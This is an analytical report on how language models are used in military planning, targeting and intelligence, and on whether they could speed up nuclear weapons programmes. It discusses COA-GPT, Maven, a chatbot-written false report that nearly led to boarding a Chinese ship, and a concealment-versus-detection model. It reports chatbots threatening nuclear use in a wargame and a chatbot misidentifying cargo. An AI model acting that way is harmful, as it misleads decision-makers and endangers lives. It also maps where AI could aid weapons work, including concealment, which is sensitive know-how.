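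Language models could also help military staffs draft courses of action. In 2023, analysts at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, said that chatbots could in theory draft detailed operations orders. Breaking Defense's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2023) reports that they expected this to take careful preparation and wanted at least one well-trained person to check any plan before anyone acted on it. A tired staff with time for only one or two plans could use a model to produce several more. The extra plans are useful if they differ in substance, for example by crossing a river at another place, and if their facts are right. A plan that sends 60-tonne tanks over a bridge built for 40 tonnes would waste the staff's time, even if the model wrote it quickly.

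The staff then wargames each plan by working through the enemy's likely reactions and its own replies. A model can play the enemy at any hour, record the game and point out steps that the officers skipped. But wargaming also prepares the officers who take part. Those who have spent an hour arguing about what to do if a bridge falls will react faster when it does, and reading a model's account of the same game may not prepare them as well.

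Writing the orders suits language models best, because much of it is putting decisions the commander has already made into a standard format. Small errors can still have large effects. A wrong first digit in a six-figure grid reference moves a location by at least 10 km. Ordinary software can catch some of these mistakes by checking every coordinate and time against the approved plan.

Whether a model saves time at any of these steps depends on how long people take to check its work and how often they have to redo it. If *d* is the time a person takes to write a document, *c* the time to check the model's draft, and *r* the share of drafts that a person must rewrite from scratch, the average time with the model is about *c* + *r* × *d*. Staff can lower this average by checking less, but the formula leaves out any errors they miss as a result. For a document that takes four hours by hand,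 1.5 hours of checking and a 30% rewrite rate give an average of 2.7 hours. With 2.5 hours of checking and a 40% rewrite rate, the average is 4.1 hours, which is slower than writing by hand.

### Ten thousand scenarios in 48 seconds

The best-known claim about speed comes from researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China. In a summary of their findings released in May 2025, they said that a system powered by DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios, each with different terrain, force deployments and other variables, in 48 seconds. They said a conventional team of planners would have needed 48 hours. Reuters reported the claim but could not verify it.

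At that speed, the system spends 4.8 milliseconds on each scenario. A typical chatbot might produce 50 tokens a second, or one every 20 milliseconds, so it could not finish even one token in that time. Generating many streams of text in parallel would be faster. But to write only 100 tokens (about 75 words) on each of the 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds, the system would have to produce about 21,000 tokens a second. That would take more than 400 streams at once, which is possible in a large data centre but would be an odd way to do the job.

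More likely, a fast simulator or a scoring formula assessed the scenarios, while DeepSeek set up the problem, chose the variables or explained the results. Computers ran combat simulations long before language models existed. If that was DeepSeek's role, most of the speed came from the simulator, and DeepSeek made it easier to use. That could still help a staff without programmers, but it would save time in preparing the simulation, which the 48 seconds may not include.

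The number of scenarios is also less impressive than it sounds, because a program can generate thousands of them from one plan and one map. Ten possible routes, ten enemy positions, ten kinds of weather and ten levels of ammunition make 10,000 combinations.

The human baseline is even less plausible. Forty-eight hours leaves about 17 seconds per scenario, or just under six minutes if a team of 20 split the work and never slept. No staff plans this way; officers usually develop a few courses of action and wargame each against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous responses. The ratio of the two times is also exactly 3,600, the number of seconds in an hour. Measured times rarely match so neatly, so at least one figure is probably a round estimate.

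A fairer test would give both teams the same simulator and only one of them the language model. The researchers would measure the time from receiving the mission to approving a plan, and ask experienced officers to grade the plans without knowing which team wrote them. The reported claim covers only one stage of planning. If a staff spends 24 hours on a plan, including six hours comparing courses of action, a tool that makes the comparison 3,600 times faster cuts the total to slightly more than 18 hours, which makes the whole process about 1.3 times as fast.

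Running more simulations gives a more precise estimate of how often a plan succeeds. If a plan succeeds in half of 100 random simulations, the 95% margin of error on its success rate is about 10 percentage points either way. With 10,000 simulations, the margin falls to about one point. This margin covers only random variation within the simulator. If the simulator assumes that enemy troops will surrender when surrounded and the real ones fight on, the estimate may be wrong by 30 points, and more runs will narrow the margin without correcting the error.

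An earlier report about Chinese military AI should also be treated with caution. In January 2024, the *South China Morning Post* reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models. The newspaper relied on the December 2023 paper in *Command Control & Simulation* that Cronin also discusses. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* calls that paper vague and confusing. It argues that the paper contains no military AI, reports no experiment on Baidu's or iFlytek's model, and shows no link with the PLA. If that reading is correct, the paper is weak evidence even of Chinese military interest in the method.

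### Experiments with plans and wargames

In *COA-GPT* (2024), Goecks and Waytowich of the US Army's research laboratory gave OpenAI models a description of a mission, the terrain and the forces, along with guidance from military doctrine. The models produced courses of action within seconds, and a human could ask for changes in plain language. The researchers then tested the plans in a version of the video game StarCraft II adapted to a military scenario, in which a force had to cross bridges and seize an objective.

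One experiment compared plans written by language models with plans from programs trained by reinforcement learning, which improve by playing a game many times and receiving a score. The language models' plans achieved the mission better but lost more friendly troops. Whether they were better overall depends on how many casualties a commander would accept to take the objective, and the game's scoring rules had already fixed that trade-off. The experiment shows that a language model can quickly write plans that a simulator can execute. It does not measure how much the models would help a military staff, because they were compared with other programs and not with trained planners using their usual tools.

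In an open-ended wargame, players describe their moves in their own words and an umpire decides what happens, whereas in a video game the computer works out the result of each move from fixed rules. A wargame player might propose to bribe a port official or broadcast a false surrender, neither of which a rule book is likely to cover. Language models can take part in open-ended wargames because they can handle any move a player puts into words.

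In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin and colleagues (2025) review 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames and sort the games by how much creative freedom players and umpires have. They argue that language models are quickly approaching expert ability in strategic planning and will one day surpass it. They also say that military organisations have already begun using the models to explore the consequences of real decisions. They therefore call for more research on whether such systems are safe and whether people can understand how the models reach their answers.

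Their prediction about expert ability is a position, and it is hard to test in open-ended games. A bad plan loses the battle in StarCraft II, but it may win a game with a human or machine umpire if the umpire finds it convincing. The problem gets worse if one model plays and another copy of it decides the outcomes, because both may make the same mistake about, say, how fast a brigade can cross a desert. A staff could reduce this risk by having human experts judge a sample of the moves without knowing who proposed them. It would also need to watch for tendencies that make a model a poor stand-in for a real leader. Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) mentions a preprint from King's College London in which chatbots almost always threatened to use nuclear weapons in a wargame.

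*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco and colleagues, 2024) argues more cautiously that commanders can use decision support systems responsibly only if they understand what machine learning does well and badly. These systems are software that sorts information or proposes options to a commander, who makes the decision. Military leaders want them, and since the arrival of language models developers have advertised products that both analyse battlefield data and act on it. The paper recommends practical measures to limit the risks.

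The main difficulty is that machine-learning systems work best on cases that resemble their training data. Developers can test a system that finds tanks in satellite photographs on thousands of labelled images, because its task is narrow. A system that advises a general on how to win a campaign has a vague task and almost no comparable cases to learn from, yet its answers may look just as confident. These limits favour tools that have a defined task, have been tested under realistic conditions, and are operated by people who know when to stop trusting them.

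Vendors could correctly reply that human planners also face wars with few comparable cases, and a model need not be perfect to be useful. But an army knows a good deal about how its officers were trained and how they performed in exercises, while it may know very little about how a newly purchased model behaves when the data are wrong.

### Maven, Claude and GenAI.mil

Targeting is the work of finding targets, choosing among them and assigning weapons. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a Georgetown University study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Probasco (2024) reported that about 20 people using the Maven Smart System could match the output of the targeting cell used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people.

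Little of this gain can have come from language models. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video using image recognition. The corps began exercises with the software in 2020, about two years before ChatGPT appeared. Maven shows images, reports and the positions of friendly forces on one screen, and lets staff pass a target from one desk to the next without copying it between systems. Much of the saving probably comes from these ordinary software features.

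The comparison also measures how many staff are needed, not how many of their decisions are correct. Twenty people who process as many targets as 2,000 have far less time for each one. They may not need that time if the software handles the routine steps well, but there are fewer people to notice if it presents an old photograph as current.

A language model can be added to such a system so that officers can question the data in plain words. Palantir, the main company behind the Maven software, announced in November 2024 that it would offer Anthropic's Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies. In March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, an expert told Euronews to expect the US to keep using Claude or another chatbot after the operations in Venezuela and Iran. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* cites Defense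 Secretary Pete Hegseth's promise that the US military was using "every tool of AI" against Iran. Neither statement shows how much faster Claude made the campaign. Measuring that would require separating Claude's contribution from those of image recognition, Maven's other software and a large air force that had prepared for the war.

The number of targets is a poor measure of success, as a US strike on the first day of that war shows. On 28 February 2026, it hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran. United Nations investigators found that it killed 157 people, about 123 of them children. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had identified outdated intelligence, flawed imagery and overreliance on Maven as contributing causes.

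Tyler Saltsman, head of the military AI company EdgeRunner AI, blamed a model trained on old data for mistaking the school for a military base. That explanation suits his business, which sells models trained for military tasks. The reported findings fit a simpler explanation, that a database still listed the building as a base. Even a newly trained model would repeat that error, so updating the database and checking a recent photograph would help more than retraining the model.

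Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project pointed out that such mistakes also happen without AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of bad map information. Lynch also cited an estimate that misidentification caused about half of the civilian deaths attributed to US forces in the Afghan cases examined. A system that identified people and buildings more reliably than soldiers do could save many lives. Higher speed alone would not have this effect, because a force that selects ten times as many targets with the same error rate will make ten times as many mistakes.

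The Pentagon has spread general-purpose language models much more widely through GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to several companies' models. The New Republic reports that Hegseth presented it as a tool to conduct research, format documents and analyse video or imagery at "unprecedented speed". In January 2026, he followed this with a strategy to accelerate military use of AI. OpenAI announced in February that ChatGPT would join the platform. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists other deals, including a reported one for SpaceXAI's Grok in February and agreements with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon in May.

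More than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months, according to TechRadar's *It almost started a war*. Individual use may be light. Even at 50 million prompts, the average user would have entered fewer than 40, or less than two a week, though some people surely use it every day and many others tried it once. These figures don't measure the hours the platform saved or the mistakes it introduced.

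### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report written with the help of a chatbot. CNN revealed the incident on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The fullest accounts come from outlets that summarised CNN's reporting.

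An analyst in Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo manifest, on which US Special Operations Command Pacific had supplied intelligence. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly identified the cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report, which went out across the military.

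Commanders reacted quickly. Four of CNN's sources said that the military moved to intercept the ship, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding.

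One source said that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The officials' decision to stop the operation supports the first claim. The second is harder to assess because, as Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* notes, there is too little public evidence to determine whether a boarding would have led to a clash between the two countries. The crew might have let the Americans search the ship, but they might also have resisted, and China could have treated the boarding as an attack.

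CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. That distinction may matter little, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". The public also doesn't know the ship's name or the exact date. Without the original manifest and the chatbot's answer, outsiders can't tell whether the model invented the cargo, misread a technical term or gave too much weight to an ambiguous intercept.

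The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command gave no immediate comment for The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Daily Caller News Foundation attributes its account of the near-miss to the Department of War, the Pentagon's current name, but the other reports trace the story to CNN's anonymous sources. Some headlines also exaggerated. TechRadar's mentions "nuclear arms on board", but the intelligence report described components.

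Using the chatbot again to write up its unchecked answer as a standard intelligence report saved the analyst some typing, but it probably made the mistake harder to catch. An analyst who sees the answer in the chatbot knows where it came from, but someone who reads the same claim in a report may assume that trained people have compared sources and weighed other explanations.

The danger is greater because real shipments are rare. As with warnings of insurgent attacks, most alerts about nuclear cargo would be false even if the chatbot were right about nearly every ship. An alert would be a good reason to recheck the manifest, but not to send armed troops.

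Humans have made a very similar mistake without a language model. In 1993, US intelligence wrongly concluded that the Chinese ship Yinhe was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. The 2026 case therefore doesn't prove that chatbots make intelligence worse on average. Proving that would require comparing error rates for reports written with and without them. The case does show that a false answer may quickly get from an analyst to an armed boarding party.

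Working practices may make a repeat more likely. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, with no single standard for verifying the tools' output. Some said AI had increased pressure on analysts to deliver reports faster. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. One source said similar false outputs had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, but gave no figures.

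Lynch told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the analyst had used a general chatbot for a task it was not designed for. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* similarly argues for matching each tool to a task. A better-suited system might quote the line of the manifest, name the component it appears to describe and list civilian uses for that component. A second analyst could then check the claim in minutes without relying on the model's conclusion.

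Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have since asked for investigations of both the ship report and the Minab strike. In a letter described in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they accuse the agencies of putting rapid adoption ahead of effective governance. They want inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access and to publish more of what they find. An inspector with the chatbot's records could also compare the minutes the analyst saved with the hours aircrews, boarding teams and senior officials spent on a false alarm.

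## Could a language model help a state or group build a nuclear weapon?

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Any other state or group that wanted to build one would have to get through several stages, from obtaining fissile material to hiding the work from inspectors. A language model can supply explanations, calculations and computer code, but not uranium or plutonium. It could therefore help more at stages where the state or group lacks information than at those where it lacks skill, material or industrial capacity.

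### What limits each stage

In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points out that the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, knew before their first test that protecting any single "secret" would not stop others from building a bomb, because the physics would soon be widely understood. Suitable materials are much scarcer, so governments have built the system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons around counting those materials. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for the relevant material in states without nuclear weapons and checks that none has gone to unknown uses.

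*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, examines how AI might affect each stage of a weapons programme. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to help most with digital work, such as modelling and data analysis, and least with work that requires people to make things. The table applies this distinction to language models.

| Stage | Main limit | What a language model could add |
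|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Material and industry | Advice to people who already run a suitable plant |
| Design | Information, and the skill to judge it | Explanations of published science, help with calculations |
| Manufacture | Skill and industry | Help with planning and with diagnosing faults |
| Testing | Material and industry | Help with simulations, which need real data to check them |
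| Delivery | Industry and skill | General engineering help |
| Concealment | Industry, because large plants are hard to hide | Help with planning and deception |

Fissile material is an even greater obstacle for a terrorist group than for a state, because no group can build an industry of that size in secret. According to Panda, only states have ever controlled the nuclear material in weapons programmes, so a group would have to steal it or receive it from a state. Bajema and Zarka therefore think AI would help such groups more with reconnaissance, the search for vulnerable people and weak security, than with physics.

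### The Nth Country Experiment

Design depends more on information than any other stage, and the US government once tested how far public information could take a newcomer. In the spring of 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Analysts used "Nth country" for the unknown state that would get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the records the government has declassified about the project.

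The physicists could read any open literature and use the laboratory's computers for unclassified calculations. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because an expert's reaction in person might have revealed that they were on the wrong track. The project took three years of part-time work, or about three person-years. Dobson and Selden didn't learn whether their design would work until after their final briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, an experienced weapons designer there, told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly the size of the Hiroshima explosion.

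This result provides a baseline for measuring uplift. Three people without a chatbot or the internet produced a credible design more than half a century ago. Even a perfect model could have saved them no more than three person-years of work. Producing the plutonium would have required far more work. C. R. Henry called plutonium the major expense and estimated that the imaginary country would spend about $60 million to build the plants and $10 million a year to run them with several hundred staff.

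The experiment doesn't show that anyone with a chatbot could do the same. When an audience member at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested not. Livermore had selected the experiment's three physicists strictly, and they ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. A model might help weaker physicists more, because they have more to learn, but they would also be worse at spotting its mistakes. The experiment also didn't test manufacture, since nobody built the device. The public can't check the experts' verdict, because government reviewers removed the conclusions about whether the design was practicable, along with most of the details.

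The laboratory's rules deliberately denied the physicists expert feedback. A chatbot seems more useful than a library in this respect, because it will criticise a draft or look for an error in a calculation at any hour. This could keep people from spending a long time on wrong approaches if the criticism is usually right, but if it is often wrong, people who have never built a weapon will find it hard to tell good advice from bad.

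### Why blueprints are not enough

Frank said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about the atomic bomb, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer. He recalled that many people after the Second World War had instead believed the bomb's secret could pass to another country on a few pieces of paper.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) develops this into a general argument. It draws on the history of weapons programmes and the recollections of designers to conclude that tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice, is crucial to making nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if design work stopped and the last designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would, in an important but qualified sense, become uninvented. A later generation would have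 to reinvent much of the work rather than simply copy the old weapons.

A summary written for The Independent gave the Manhattan Project as an example. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

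*Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, defines explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols, and so store, copy and transfer by impersonal means such as documents or computer files. A language model is another such means, and a good one, because it can adapt an explanation to the reader. Tacit knowledge is what people have not put into words "and perhaps cannot". A model might use general science to work out a step that someone could write down but nobody has. A better explanation will help much less when the step depends on manual skill gained through practice.

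Which skills are tacit also changes over time. Dennis's 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of a method for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Manufacturers later built the skill into a machine that any laboratory can buy. AI could have a similar effect if companies build it into equipment that does the skilled work, but a state or group would then need the equipment as well as the model.

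The best evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge comes from people who had the documents and still struggled. Dennis describes several such cases:

- The Soviet Union received documents from Klaus Fuchs, a spy inside the Manhattan Project, but still needed four years, slightly longer than the project itself had taken.
- Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, Fuchs among them. After the United States cut off cooperation in 1946, they had to reconstruct much of the work and ended up with a somewhat different weapon.
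- The Livermore laboratory, founded in 1952, had access to all of Los Alamos's written knowledge, yet its first two test devices failed. One explosion was too weak to knock down the tower that held it.
- Pakistan, according to news reports, received a weapon's blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs from China in 1982. The gift seems to have done little to speed up its programme.

Most of these cases involved other obstacles besides missing skill. The Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry in those four years. Livermore's designers wanted weapons completely different from those of Los Alamos, whereas the three physicists of the 1960s could rely on the known success of 1945. The Pakistani case comes closest to isolating the effect of missing skill, since the country reportedly had blueprints and material, but the evidence for it is the weakest.

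Dennis says a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme but doesn't stop it. A programme without it will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. The US laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War they had only about 50 people at that level.

If a lack of skill mainly slows a team down, though, a model could save some of that time without replacing the skilled person. It might help the team see why an attempt failed and avoid repeating the mistake. In the biology trial, models probably gave people modest help with laboratory work, which suggests that the benefit can extend to hands-on tasks. It is unknown how much of it would carry over to nuclear work, where materials are rarer and far less experience has been published.

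### How much time could a model save?

Suppose that a weapons programme takes ten years, and that information limits the pace for two of them, when people mostly read, calculate and design. The other eight years go into building plants, producing material and learning to manufacture. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any country.

A model that makes the information-bound work ten times as fast cuts that work from 2 years to 0.2, and the whole programme from 10 years to 8.2. Making the work a hundred times as fast saves 1.98 years instead of 1.8. If the model helps with nothing else, it can't save more than two years, so the whole programme can go at most 1.25 times as fast.

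Even that saving assumes that the information-bound work is on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date. If designers work while builders put up the plants, the design may be ready years before the material. Finishing the design sooner would then not produce the weapon any earlier.

A state that already held enough fissile material could gain much more. It might need only three years to build a weapon, two of them for information-bound work. Speeding up that work tenfold would again save 1.8 years, which is 60% of this shorter programme. Other governments would have about 14 months to notice and respond, instead of three years.

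The result also changes if the model helps with the physical work. In the ten-year programme, advice on faults and scheduling that shortened the other eight years by a tenth would save a further 0.8 years. But bad advice could just as easily delay the programme, and a wrong answer that misdirected the builders for two years would cancel the entire gain from faster design.

### "Efficiency, not accessibility"

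Bajema and Zarka asked specialists this question in a year-long study funded by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The study combined a literature review, interviews, a survey and a workshop. The survey had about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and each respondent answered the parts that matched their expertise. Between 20 and 42 people answered each nuclear question. They came from government, universities and companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries.

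Bajema and Zarka sum up the nuclear findings as "efficiency, not accessibility". Most respondents agreed that predictive AI, which finds patterns in specialised data, could help with simulations and other design work if good data were available. They thought generative AI, which includes language models, would be only a modest aid. They thought AI might help improve and repair existing operations for enrichment, the process that turns natural uranium into weapon material, though scarce data and the complexity of the work would limit this. Across all three types of weapon, respondents broadly thought AI would speed up the work of people who already have expertise and resources, but would not put others on an equal footing with them.

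The finding fits the history of tacit knowledge, but it is a collection of opinions. With 20 answers to a question, each person's answer shifts the result by five percentage points. The published summary reports majorities with words such as "most" rather than percentages. Bajema and Zarka chose respondents who advise or support governments. These people know how weapons programmes work, but they may share assumptions about what a newcomer would find hard. The respondents answered in or before 2025, and Bajema and Zarka warn that rapid progress in AI could quickly make the assessment out of date.

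States with existing expertise may not all benefit equally. Bajema and Zarka expect little benefit for the design work of established nuclear powers, which perfected their weapons long ago. They see more room for help in states that are newly developing nuclear capabilities. The largest gain may therefore go to a country with engineers, reactors and money but no weapon, like the one in the three-year example, for which faster design could matter a great deal.

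### Hiding a programme and finding it

Saving time does little for a secret programme if other states discover it first. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) therefore treats AI as part of a race between technologies that help a state build and hide a programme and those that help others find it.

AI could help hide a nuclear programme by replacing some of the specialists it would otherwise have to recruit, and by making simulations good enough to replace some tests that outsiders might notice. Software also helps detect such programmes, though little of this work needs a language model. Analysts already use it to search satellite images and find suspicious patterns in trade, shipping and financial records. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, and the IAEA is applying AI to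 remote monitoring.

Allison and Herzog expect AI's usefulness to nuclear weapons programmes to grow more steadily than the ability to detect those programmes. Companies keep developing general-purpose AI for ordinary customers, and a model that gets better at mathematics and engineering also becomes more useful to a weapons programme. Detection tends to improve suddenly after a crisis. For instance, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the IAEA gained wider inspection powers in states that consent to them. Even when a promising detection method exists, disputes over sovereignty, secrecy and reliability may delay its use for years.

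#### The model's equations

Allison and Herzog turn this race into a mathematical model. An index of the ability to hide starts at 20, and an index of the ability to detect starts at 50. The units are arbitrary, and only the gap between the two matters. The hiding index grows along an S-shaped curve:

P(t) = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here *t* is the time in years and *g* is the growth rate. The index is capped at 120 to represent the limits that physics and the supply of material impose even on a programme with superhuman design software. The detection index rises from 50 to 55 in year 3 and to 59 in year 7.

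The gap, *A*, is the hiding index minus the detection index. It determines the probability that others detect an attempt:

probability of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4A))

The 0.10 means that others always have at least a 10% chance of finding the hiders, however good the hiders become. The chance is 55% when the two indices are equal. It falls steeply around that point, from about 98% when hiding is ten points behind to about 12% when it is ten points ahead.

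The model then assumes that states begin secret attempts at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. Allison and Herzog get this figure by giving each of about ten technically advanced states a 0.5% chance of starting an attempt each year. The model multiplies the rate by the chance of escaping detection and adds up the results over ten years to get the expected number of undetected attempts.

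The simulations use three scenarios for the growth of the hiding index. "Limited AI" follows the spread of technologies such as 3D printing, "Disruptive AI" roughly follows the two-year doubling of transistors on computer chips, and "Transformative AI" follows a seven-month doubling of AI systems' abilities. In some runs, detection gets three large early upgrades, called a "moonshot". In others, weak detection encourages more states to try, which can raise the rate of attempts up to fourfold.

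| | Limited AI | Disruptive AI | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial doubling time of the hiding index | 36 months | 25 months | 7 months |
| Year in which hiding overtakes detection | 6.3 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Expected undetected attempts in ten years | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| With better detection | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| With more states tempted to try | 0.17 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| With both changes | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

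If the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years is 0.17, the chance of at least one is 16%. The chance rises to 33% for an expected number of 0.40 and 76% for 1.44. Better detection helps greatly if AI progresses slowly, but hardly at all in the fastest scenario, because concealment overtakes detection too soon.

A short calculation approximates the first row of results. The chance of detection falls so steeply that nearly all the risk comes from the years after hiding overtakes detection. In those years, about 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 attempts escape detection annually. The Limited AI scenario has 3.7 such years, which gives 3.7 × 0.045 ≈ 0.17. The same calculation gives 0.25 and 0.40 for the other two scenarios, almost exactly the published values.

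#### What the results depend on

The model therefore mostly estimates when hiding will overtake detection, and the result follows from growth rates that Allison and Herzog borrowed from other technologies. A chatbot that can complete software tasks twice as long as last year's chatbot could does not necessarily make a nuclear plant twice as easy to hide. Allison and Herzog acknowledge the deep uncertainty and offer the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast.

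The estimate counts attempts, not finished weapons, and a state could escape detection for ten years and still fail to produce enough material. The assumed rate of attempts is also uncertain. Allison and Herzog support it with secret programmes discovered after 1991, but this evidence leaves out any programmes that were never found.

Some conclusions are also fragile. In the Limited AI scenario, better detection nearly eliminates the risk because the detection index reaches 82, while the hiding index is still just below 80 when the ten years end. Under the same equations, hiding would overtake detection about four months later without further upgrades to detection.

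Allison and Herzog also write that raising the floor from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the fastest cases. But by their equation, the largest possible chance of escaping detection would fall only from 90% to 85%, which lowers the expected number of undetected attempts by about 6%. In their own sensitivity analysis, cutting the floor from 25% to 5% raises the risk by only about a quarter, which is consistent with the smaller figure.

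Allison and Herzog discuss an objection from the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who suggests that states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they have in the past. They reply that general-purpose AI is already so common that most states have people who can use it, much as Ukraine's military drone operations grew out of a community of hobby racers. The comparison is helpful for software skills but less convincing for nuclear work, because newcomers to weapons work can't practise every weekend with cheap parts as drone racers can.

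Bajema and Zarka add that commercial research overlaps much less with nuclear weapons than with biology or chemistry. Useful nuclear data are often classified, so a model may have general scientific ability but lack the specialised examples that would make it reliable. Which side is right depends largely on how far general ability can make up for missing data, which experiments could help to determine.

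### Testing models for nuclear uplift

A controlled trial like the one in biology would be harder to run for nuclear weapons, and its results would be much harder to publish. Under US law, information about nuclear weapon design is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person used only public sources. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment, for example, needed security clearances to work on their own ideas.

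The same rule would limit what testers could reveal if a model contributed to a credible design, and they could reveal less the more useful its answers were. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic to assess the nuclear risks of its models. A government agency with access to real designs can recognise a dangerous answer that an outside researcher would miss. But readers of a developer's safety report can't examine that evidence and have to trust the summary.

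Testers could publish more if they used harmless tasks in place of weapons work. They might ask people to solve problems in civilian nuclear engineering or repair unfamiliar equipment, with and without a model, and measure speed and errors. These tests would help settle whether a model can help people learn practical skills faster, a question on which much of the disagreement depends, but they would provide little evidence about the secret parts of weapon design.

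Bajema and Zarka recommend that governments support research to establish a baseline for many leading models and then test them often. For an open-weight model, a useful test would also have to cover versions that the testers had fine-tuned on technical material, because testing only the original model would not show what a capable state could turn it into.

### Models in the weapons laboratories

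The laboratories that already design nuclear weapons are in the best position to benefit from language models. At a Federation of American Scientists meeting in February 2026, specialists listed research and development among eight possible uses of AI in the nuclear field. This use would involve automating some weapons research, especially where the laboratories have a lot of data, such as on simulated explosions and the ageing and safety of warheads. The specialists considered this less risky than using AI to advise leaders in a crisis.

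Weapons designers rely on simulation programs they call codes. Dennis cites research showing that 10% to 30% of US nuclear tests served to check whether the codes predicted explosions accurately. Designers were often happy if the result came within 25% of the prediction. A designer who uses a language model to write or speed up part of a code can compare the code's output with decades of test records and ask experienced colleagues whether it looks right.

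If a model saves a weapons laboratory six months, that shows what it can do for experts who already have material, codes and data. It might save a newcomer much less time, because a newcomer lacks the records and colleagues needed to tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

The laboratories' use of AI could still help a newcomer indirectly. Bajema and Zarka warn that if states digitise more weapons information for AI systems, attackers will have more to steal and may use AI to steal it. A thief could then give a downloaded model the specialised data it now lacks, but would still need the fissile material.

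## Do language models help with nuclear planning, warning and crisis decisions?

A nuclear-armed state must be able to detect an attack, track an opponent's forces, choose targets and advise its leaders in a crisis. Much of this work starts with radar, satellite and sonar signals, which specialised software interprets better than a language model could. Language models are better suited to helping people turn those signals into reports, plans and advice.

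### Where a language model would fit

| Task | What it relies on most | What a language model could add |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of attack | Infrared satellites and radar, with software that classifies their signals | A summary of the warning and of other intelligence |
| Tracking forces | Image recognition, sonar processing and intercepted signals | Translation and sorting of reports |
| Choosing targets | Databases of sites, and software that matches weapons to them | Drafts of plans, and checks for contradictions between documents |
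| Advising leaders | People's knowledge of the opponent and of their own forces | Options, objections and guesses about the opponent's reaction |

Officers who receive a warning of attack need a few facts, such as how many missiles are coming and where they are heading. A language model can hardly make such a short message quicker to read. Judging whether the sensors are right and what the other side intends takes longer, and leaders may have only minutes to do it if they plan to fire before the enemy's missiles land, a policy called launch on warning. In a slower crisis they may have days or weeks, and a model could help their staff read and write the far larger amount of text involved.

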